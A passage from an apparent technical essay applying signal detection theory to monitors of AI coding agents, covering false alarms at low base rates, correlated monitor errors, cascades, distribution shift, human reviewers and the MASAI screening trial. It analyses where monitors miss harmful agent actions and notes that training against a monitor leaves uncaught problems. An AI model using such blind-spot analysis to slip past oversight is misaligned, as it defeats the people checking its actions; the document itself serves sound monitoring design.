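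Detection stayed at 99% to 100%, and d' changed little, from 2.42 to 2.66. But at such high detection rates, d' depends on very few misses. There were about four in 285 judgments without an account, and none with a detailed one. The rise in false alarms is therefore better established than the stability of d'. The size of that rise depended strongly on the model. When the account falsely claimed to have checked the broken requirement, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6.

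Qwen's stated confidence could not be used to correct the shift, because it averaged 94.4 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

Replacing the model under the same prompt can change the alarm rate even more. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), five language models judged which of 301 passages written by models trained on old Polish texts expressed prejudice. The share they flagged ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, although four of them had identical written criteria and the fifth had a slightly older version. Amending the criteria changed no model's rate by more than 1.7 percentage points, but the amendment mainly concerned incomplete passages. These rates don't show whether the models differed in d' or only in their thresholds. Either way, a threshold set for one model may not suit its replacement.

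People tend to flag less readily when events are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this as the prevalence effect, and warns that annotators who see the same low base rate may come to miss the same events. A language model that judges each case in a separate request does not see earlier cases, but its prompt can include the base rate.

Laubrock tested this by changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. By Bayes' theorem, this should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log odds that any given text is AI-written. The models without post-training added only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models added 3.67 to 10.93. For post-trained Gemma 3 4B, stating the share of human texts before the share of AI texts reduced the shift from 10.65 to 5.61. Across all the comparisons, the threshold c moved by an average of 1.19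 and the sensitivity d' by only 0.14, so the stated share mostly affected the threshold, by an amount that would be hard to predict.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found that stating the prevalence in the prompt had little influence on which studies a model selected and no demonstrable benefit. An operator probably does better to leave it out and account for prevalence when setting the threshold.

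If a prompt shifts every score by the same amount, the operator can restore the false-positive rate by resetting the threshold on fresh harmless cases. A monitor that gives only yes or no can't be adjusted this way. In a cascade, an unnoticed shift at stage 1 also changes what reaches stage 2. In the original example, if stage 1's threshold rose by half a standard deviation, the cascade's detection rate would fall from 54% to 44%. False alarms would also fall, so the change might look like an improvement.

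### Errors that monitors share

Using different kinds of models doesn't guarantee different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each judge assessed the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine human-labelled test sets of essays, chatbot replies and other material.

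Researchers took the 12 most confident errors of Jev, a decision model, on each of seven test sets that used graded scales. Three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, they would have matched about 50% of the time, allowing for each model's general tendency to grade high or low. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors (95%).

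Some of Jev's confident errors may not be real errors. Of the 72 on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about. The test was also about the quality of texts rather than rare harmful events.

Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated cascades in which Jev kept its confident answers and passed the rest to a language model. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, no cascade in the main test beat the best single judge by more than 2.0 percentage points. Jev's confident wrong answers never reached the language model, which would usually have given the same wrong answers anyway. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts didn't reliably improve the results either.

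The thresholds also worked less well on new data. The cascade beat the best single judge on five of the nine test sets when its thresholds were chosen with hindsight, but on only three when they were tuned on half of the data and tested on the other half, and the results were on average 0.8 points worse. Still, on seven test sets, a cascade with a threshold tuned on half of the data matched the best language model at less than half its cost.

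To measure how far two monitors' errors overlap, an operator has to run both on every case in a labelled sample. The logs of a working cascade aren't enough, because stage 2 never sees the cases that stage 1 cleared. The operator then counts shared errors separately for harmless cases and for events. Suppose each of two monitors flags 100 of 10,000 harmless actions and misses 60 of 200 harmful ones. If they share 30 false alarms and 45 misses, the results are:

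| | If errors were independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions that both flag | 1 | 30 |
| Harmless actions that at least one flags | 199 | 170 |
| Harmful actions that both flag | 98 | 125 |
| Harmful actions that at least one flags | 182 | 155 |

At these thresholds, a cascade that requires both flags catches more harmful actions than the product of the rates predicts, but it raises 30 times as many false alarms as predicted. An "any" rule raises fewer false alarms than predicted but misses 45 harmful actions instead of the predicted 18.

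Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, say that a two-stage cascade multiplies the likelihood ratios of its stages, but that this advantage disappears when the stages' errors correlate. In this example, a flag from one monitor has a likelihood ratio of 70 (70% divided by 1%). Two flags would have a ratio of 4,900 if they were independent, but the measured ratio is about 210 (62.5% divided by 0.3%). The second flag is still useful, but it multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 70.

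Pooling harmless and harmful cases would hide most of this. The two monitors give the same verdict on 98.6% of harmless actions, mainly because both clear nearly all of them. Good monitors also agree on pooled data because both respond to harmful actions. For the same reason, when the monitors give scores, the operator should calculate the correlation between them separately for harmless and harmful cases.

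A single monitor's total can also be correct even when many of its individual labels are wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the language model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, exactly the true share, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

Two monitors can miss the same actions more often than their overall miss rates imply, even if they have no flaw in common. Suppose half of all harmful actions are obvious, so that both monitors always catch them, and each monitor independently misses 60% of the rest. Each monitor then misses 30% of all harmful actions, and both miss the same 18%, twice the 9% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. A test set with many obvious actions can therefore overstate how well two monitors catch faint ones, and how correlated their errors are among cases of similar difficulty.

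### What the monitor can see

In the first table of coding actions, deleting logs made up 1% of harmless actions and 13% of harmful ones, a likelihood ratio of 13. Suppose the user had asked for 90% of the harmless deletions and 10% of the harmful ones. A monitor that sees the user's messages can tell requested deletions from unrequested ones. An unrequested deletion has a likelihood ratio of 117, and a requested one only 1.4. Flagging only the unrequested deletions cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, while the detection rate falls only from 13% to 11.7%.

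A monitor that receives only commands gets the same input in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. Adding monitors with the same view wouldn't help. If at least one monitor receives the user's messages, a combined detector can use that evidence on every action. A cascade can use it only if that monitor is at stage 1, or if stage 1 escalates the deletion for another reason. A stage 1 with a narrow view therefore needs a loose threshold for actions whose meaning depends on information it doesn't receive.

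An AI monitor can raise a false alarm because of how evidence is presented, even when the evidence is there. In half of their tests, Chen and colleagues hid which restaurant each review described, and the models cited this in about 60% of their false alarms in those tests. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated the complaint and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. The models still raised false alarms on some correct recommendations, often because no review confirmed that a requirement was met.

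More text can also bring in irrelevant influences. Operators sometimes put several cases into one prompt to save money, which makes each case part of the context for the others. Hida and colleagues found that batching changed a model's selections more than stating the prevalence did, and that the effect varied with how common relevant studies were. *Judged in Company* (2026) also reports that batching makes a model's verdict on one item depend on the others. Operators who batch cases in production should therefore test the monitor on batches with a realistic mix, in which nearly every case is harmless.

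A language model may not use evidence in its answer even when that evidence is in the prompt. In Laubrock's newspaper texts, most models' answers had a d' near or below zero. Probes on the same models' activations had a median d' of 2.66, and a classifier that only counted words did at least as well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 or more. The probes and the word counter had labelled training examples, while the language models had to rely on the question. A simple trained classifier can therefore be useful alongside a much larger prompted model.

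### When the signal changes

A measured detection rate applies to the events in the test. If the monitored system changes, a signal can weaken, disappear or reverse. Laubrock trained probes to recognise AI writing in newspaper texts and then applied them to chat messages. For the Gemma 3 models, the median d' was about −0.5, because features that marked AI writing in one kind of text marked human writing in the other. Retraining a model can cause similar problems because a probe depends on that model's particular activations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so detection rates measured on earlier models may not apply to it.

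Suppose the command monitor stops distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones, while its scores on harmless actions and the reviewer's performance stay the same. The overall false-positive rate remains 1%, but detection falls in every design:

| Design | Caught before | Caught after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined detector | 46% | 30% |
| Cascade, reviewer reads 50% of harmless actions | 40% | 24% |
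| Cascade, reviewer reads 10% of harmless actions | 30% | 8% |

The combined detector performs worse because it still gives weight to a score that is now noise. In the cascades, stage 1 now selects harmful actions no more often than harmless ones, so only 50% or 10% of harmful actions reach the reviewer. The cascade with the lowest cost is also the most vulnerable. Sending the reviewer a small random sample of cleared actions might let the operator notice the change.

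The number of alarms is a poor indicator of whether a monitor has started missing more harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the false-positive rate is 0.5%, a fall in detection from 80% to 40% changes the share of flagged actions only from 0.508% to 0.504%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes checking a language model's recall and false-positive rate against set limits, and correcting its estimates with a validation set from the same period. Applying this to a monitor means regularly running events with known labels through it and replacing those events as the monitored system changes.

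If developers use a monitor's alarms to train problems out of a model, the problems that remain will tend to be ones the monitor doesn't catch. The monitor's detection rate could then stay high on the old test events while falling on current ones.

### How many labelled events a test needs

Testing a detector at a very low false-positive rate requires enough harmless cases to set the threshold. With 10,000 harmless cases and a target rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. For a detector with a d' of 2, the detection rate would then be between 10% and 18%, and collecting more events would not narrow that range.

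The number of events needed depends on what the operator wants to establish. The counts in the first three rows below are for 95% confidence, and those in the last two are for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Aim | Labelled events |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate a detection rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points | about 100 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | about 380 |
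| Show that detection is at least 95%, if the monitor misses none | 59 |
| Distinguish a combined detector that catches 46% from a cascade that catches 40%, on separate events | about 1,060 for each |
| Distinguish them on the same events, if they disagree on 15% | about 320 |

Running both designs on the same events saves a lot of labelling, because only the events on which they disagree affect the comparison. The 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode would be enough to reveal a large difference between designs, but too few to reveal a six-point difference.

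These figures assume that the events are independent. If an operator writes ten scenarios and generates 50 variants of each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 events provide about as much information as 46 independent ones. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by treating their 19 tasks, rather than the 4,551 judgments, as the independent units.

Wrong labels distort a monitor's measured performance more when events are rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) considers a perfect diagnostic model when 10% of patients have a disease. If a language model supplies the labels and wrongly marks 10% of healthy patients as ill, the diagnostic model's measured detection rate falls from 100% to about 53%, because nearly half of the supposed cases are healthy. With one event in 1,000 and only 1% of harmless cases mislabelled,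 a perfect monitor would appear to catch 9% of events. If the monitor shared the labelling model's errors, its false alarms would count as detections, which could make it look better than it is. People should therefore check the positive labels.

Finding real events among the cases that a monitor cleared is harder still. Suppose a monitor's alarms contain 100 confirmed events, and reviewers find two more in a random 1% of the cases it cleared. Each of those two represents about 100 missed events, so the estimated detection rate is 100 out of 300, or 33%. But two events in a 1% sample are compatible with about 24 to 720 misses, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 81%.

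## False alarms when events are rare, and the people who answer them

Suppose a company's coding agents take a million actions a day, and one in 100,000 is harmful, a rate invented for this example. Their monitor catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the overall rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode. On an average day, the monitor flags about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 480 is real.

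Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of harm after an alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio of the alarm

The odds before the alarm are 1 to 99,999. The alarm is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.004, or about 208, and it raises the odds to about 1 to 480.

For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only 8.3 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.0008%. Raising the threshold can achieve this, but it also makes the monitor miss more events. The monitor's error rates imply a d' of 3.6 in the Gaussian model, and the table shows the effect of moving the threshold.

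| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 8.3 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.001% | 2.6 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.0001% | 1.3 | 1 | 56% |

At 50% precision, this monitor catches only about 14% of harmful actions. To catch 83% at that precision, it would need a d' of about 5.3. Adding the scores of two independent monitors, each with a d' of 3.6, would come close, catching 79% at a false-positive rate of 0.0008%. But real monitors share errors, and the Gaussian model may be inaccurate this far into the tail, so it needs checking. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than 0.0008%, an operator would need to run the monitor on about 360,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

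The absence of an alarm is much less informative than it seems. With the original threshold, an action that the monitor clears has a 99.9998% chance of being harmless, but the chance was already 99.999% before the monitor checked it.

### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it.

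His example is a small installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the prevalence is 20 in a million. Even if the system detects every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be as low as 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it detects only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, precision falls from 66% to 58%. Precision falls much further, from 66% to 17%, if the system still detects every intrusion but its false-positive rate is ten times higher.

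Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 100 false alarms a day. He calculated that about 2% of alarms would then be real. He concluded that operators should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect, because comparing them with the number of harmless events makes almost any system look good.

Axelsson also compared this requirement with published tests, in which several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those that looked for unusual behaviour did worst. Some of the best systems came close to the required performance, but he doubted that their results would hold up in use. In the largest test, detection fell sharply on new kinds of attack while false alarms didn't rise. He suspected that false alarms didn't rise because the harmless traffic had stayed the same, so the test didn't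 show how the detectors would react to unfamiliar but harmless activity. AI monitors face the same risk when an operator sets the threshold using last month's harmless sessions and users then start a new kind of project.

The argument depends on the unit of analysis, as Axelsson acknowledged. If a harmful coding session contains 30 suspicious actions, the monitor has many chances to detect it, and the operator can count sessions instead of actions. Repeated alarms are also stronger evidence of harm than a single alarm. After two alarms, the probability of harm would be about 30% if their errors were independent, and lower if they weren't.

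### Setting the threshold by cost

Acting on every intrusion alarm is expensive, but a detection system is useless if its operators ignore the alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and analyses policies in which the response depends on a waiting time. A more general approach is to compare the losses from a false alarm with the losses from a miss.

Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the monitor has seen. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the net cost of a miss, which is the harm that an alarm would have prevented minus the cost of responding to it. Raising an alarm is worthwhile if q × C_M is greater than (1 − q) × C_F. In other words, the odds of harm, q/(1 − q), must exceed C_F/C_M. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the likelihood ratio L times p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. The operator should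 therefore raise an alarm when

L > (1 − p)/p × C_F/C_M

This is the same kind of rule as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the cutoff depends on prevalence and how bad each kind of error is, instead of on a chosen false-positive rate.

Suppose a miss has a net cost of $10,000. The next table applies the formula to the monitor with a d' of 3.6 and three possible responses to an alarm.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Likelihood-ratio threshold | Harmful actions flagged (of 10) | False alarms a day |
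| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person investigates | $20 | 200 | 6.3 | 530 |
| The system blocks the action | $1 | 10 | 8.8 | 7,300 |
| A second model rechecks it | $0.02 | 0.22 | 9.9 | 83,000 |

The recheck costs one cent to run and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, at $1 each, so sending it a harmless action costs two cents on average. It catches 90% of harmful actions, so failing to send it one has a net cost of about $9,000. The resulting threshold is below 1, so the monitor should escalate some actions even when their scores are weak evidence that they are harmless.

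If the two models make independent errors, rechecking gives about 8.9 correct blocks and 830 false ones, while blocking straight away gives 8.8 correct blocks and 7,300 false ones. A recheck that takes little compute can therefore remove most of the false blocks without reducing detection, because it lets the first monitor use a much looser threshold.

A well-chosen threshold can still have low precision. When a person investigates, only about one alarm in 86 is real, but investigating is still worthwhile because a miss costs 500 times as much as an investigation. The practical problem is staffing. At 20 minutes each, 530 investigations a day take nearly 180 hours, which requires more than 20 full-time reviewers. An operator with fewer reviewers has to raise the threshold, as if each investigation cost more.

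The operator will rarely have accurate estimates of the prevalence or the harm a miss would do. A tenfold error in either estimate changes the likelihood-ratio threshold tenfold, but it changes detection by less. If the threshold for blocking rose from 10 to 100, the monitor would flag 7.0 harmful actions instead of 8.8, and false alarms would fall from 7,300 to about 1,000.

### The reviewer as a last stage

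People who answer the alarms are the last stage of a cascade. An automated subsystem compares a process with what is expected in normal operation and alerts a human operator, who is also monitoring the process. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to this arrangement in automated factories, aircraft flight decks and power-plant control rooms.

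The person reviewing the alarms also has a d' and a threshold. Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 3 reads the 4,000 false alarms and 8.3 true ones from the first example. If they dismiss 99% of the false alarms, they confirm 75% of the true ones, which is about six a day, along with 40 false ones. If they dismiss 99.9% of the false alarms, they confirm only about four true ones and four false ones. With the same monitor, the whole system then catches 39% of harmful actions instead of 62%.

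A cascade of models usually works best with a loose first stage, but a person has limited hours. The next table assumes one reviewer who works eight hours a day and confirms no more than one false alarm. Their d' is 3 at five minutes per alarm and grows with the square root of the time spent, as it would if they were adding up independent pieces of evidence.

| Monitor's false-positive rate | Alarms a day | Time per alarm | True alarms received | True alarms confirmed |
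| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 4,008 | 7 seconds | 8.3 | almost none |
| 0.1% | 1,007 | 29 seconds | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 105 | 5 minutes | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.001% | 13 | 38 minutes | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The loosest threshold sends the reviewer the most harmful actions, but the reviewer confirms the fewest of them. The exact figures depend on the invented relationship between time and accuracy, but any human reviewer has some limit of this kind. That limit is a good reason to put a model between a loose first stage and a person.

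Grading alarms by severity can also reduce the number to a manageable level. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised roughly 1,000 moderate-level alerts. That is about seven a day, or at most one per 10,000 agent runs, and a small team could read them all. But many of the alerts came from staff tests, so the total is a poor guide to the monitor's precision on ordinary work.

A reviewer adds more if they can consult evidence that the monitor didn't have. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, had people work with an automated alarm to spot abnormal states in a system. The information used by the person and the alarm overlapped fully, partly or not at all. The more it overlapped, the worse the pair told abnormal states from normal ones, and the alarm's benefits didn't always outweigh its drawbacks. A reviewer of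 coding alarms should therefore see the user's request and the rest of the session as well as the flagged command.

Showing reviewers the monitor's score instead of just an alarm may also help. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that indicated how likely a signal was, while operators also did a tracking task. These graded alarms could help operators divide their attention between the tasks, and didn't necessarily demand more of it. Operators combined the extra information with their own judgment.

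### Why people stop responding to alarms

The calculations for the reviewer assume a fixed threshold, but repeated false alarms can change it. In the cry-wolf effect, people who have seen many false alarms respond more slowly or less often to later alarms, including real ones.

Axelsson expected low precision to teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if the officer had enough time to investigate every one. He had set a target of 50% precision, but research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators would already have stopped trusting a system at that level. He noted that nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection, so his 50% is a rough guess about human tolerance and shouldn't be used as a universal standard.

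People also tend to make poor use of automated advice that is sometimes wrong. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that they often disregard such advice even when it could help them. In its experiment, participants received a yes-or-no judgment from an automated aid, along with an estimate of the aid's certainty. To measure how much is lost, the paper compared their performance with models of how efficiently people could combine that advice with their own observations.

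Rarity can have a similar effect without any alarms. The prevalence effect described earlier also appears in visual search experiments, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Its causes are disputed. Some experiments suggested that many misses were hasty key presses, because the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Other experiments, which used more complex images, found the effect even when people could make corrections.

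Part of the effect may be a reasonable change of threshold. Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 3 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. By the cost formula, they should catch 93% of events when half of all cases are real, but only 58% when one case in 50 is, even though their ability to tell real cases from false alarms hasn't changed. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the operator can tell the reviewer so, which should lower their threshold. This won't help a reviewer who has stopped reading carefully, because their d' has fallen too.

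An operator can check for both problems by mixing known harmful and harmless cases into the review queue. The harmful cases also make events less rare for reviewers. But the added cases take up review time, and reviewers might learn to recognise them.

### Developers and a classifier on the same commands

The evidence closest to AI monitoring comes from Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of auto mode's classifier and human reviewers on the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published it in August, when it made auto mode the default on several plans.

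Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

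The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one side caught, from which we can work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would stop 943, only six more than the classifier alone. If a block required both, they would stop 137. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of the ones it blocked, so the two share some errors. If other people behave like these testers, asking a person to approve every command that the classifier allows would add many interruptions and catch very little.

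The commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers probably missed them more through inattention than because the evidence was faint. Testers also refused fewer commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The cry-wolf and prevalence effects would produce this decline, but tiredness would look similar. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose where in each session to place the command, so testers with long sessions might also have differed from those with short ones.

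The test has no false-alarm rate for either side, so it can't fully separate better discrimination from a lower threshold. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts, and the earlier test of auto mode found a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If these were the false-alarm rates here, d' would be roughly 0.8 for the testers and 3.9 for the classifier. That gap is probably too large for a difference in thresholds to explain most of it, even though the figures come from different people, tasks and versions of the classifier.

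Anthropic also ran the test itself, comparing people with a classifier it had built, and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. An independent test on real projects that also scored harmless prompts would be much more convincing.

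Anthropic studied real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged between May and June 2026, using a model to grade harm. A severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, so the comparison doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

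The number of alarms can be misleading. At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that it was useful. But false alarms alone would produce that result if the classifier checked an average of about 26 actions per session, with a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors. Someone would have to review the refusals to find out how many were correct.

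Users seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections happen only because the user prefers another approach, so the figure isn't a detection rate. Still, it suggests that people may be more useful reviewing a few substantial decisions than hundreds of individual commands.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides stronger evidence about people working with an AI that sorts their cases. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the detection results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

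The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or below, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores. Because at least one radiologist read every examination, the AI's threshold didn't put a fixed limit on detection, unlike the first stage of a plain cascade.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for at least two years to count interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. The table combines both papers' findings.

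| | AI-supported | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of recalls | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. In the Gaussian model, d' rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so the increase in detection didn't come only from radiologists recalling women more readily.

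The result for interval cancers is less certain. The trial met its stated aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, but it didn't show that interval cancers became less common. ecancer, a cancer news site, reported a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

The increase in the detection rate also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers counted each cancer as either detected at screening or missed until the interval. AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't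 measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring, since many of the extra ones were small invasive tumours and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

In the MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues also tried to use the prevalence effect. They showed radiologists the risk scores so that the radiologists would know how common cancer was among the examinations in front of them. They expected this to reduce false positives in the low-risk group and misses in the high-risk group. The trial can't show whether it worked, because the same radiologists also had the AI's marks and a different reading schedule.

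The radiologists were told to recall women the AI ranked in roughly the highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. This helped to keep false positives low. The result therefore depended heavily on skilled people, 14 of whom had more than five years of experience in reading screening images. A final check by these radiologists is very different from one by a developer who approves commands between other tasks.

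Prevalence also differs. Roughly eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that appeared at screening or before the next round. At the coding example's prevalence of one in 100,000, with the same detection and false-positive rates, only about one recall in 1,900 would be correct.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This is an "any may flag" rule followed by human review. It keeps the radiologists' initial readings independent of the AI but does not reduce their number.

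That independence may be valuable. Sánchez reports smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. These studies are weaker than MASAI, and other changes over time could explain the drop in the colonoscopy study. If the effect is real, people who work with a monitor could gradually start to miss what it misses. MASAI's radiologists were instructed to read each examination before turning on the AI's marks, although they could see its risk score from the start.
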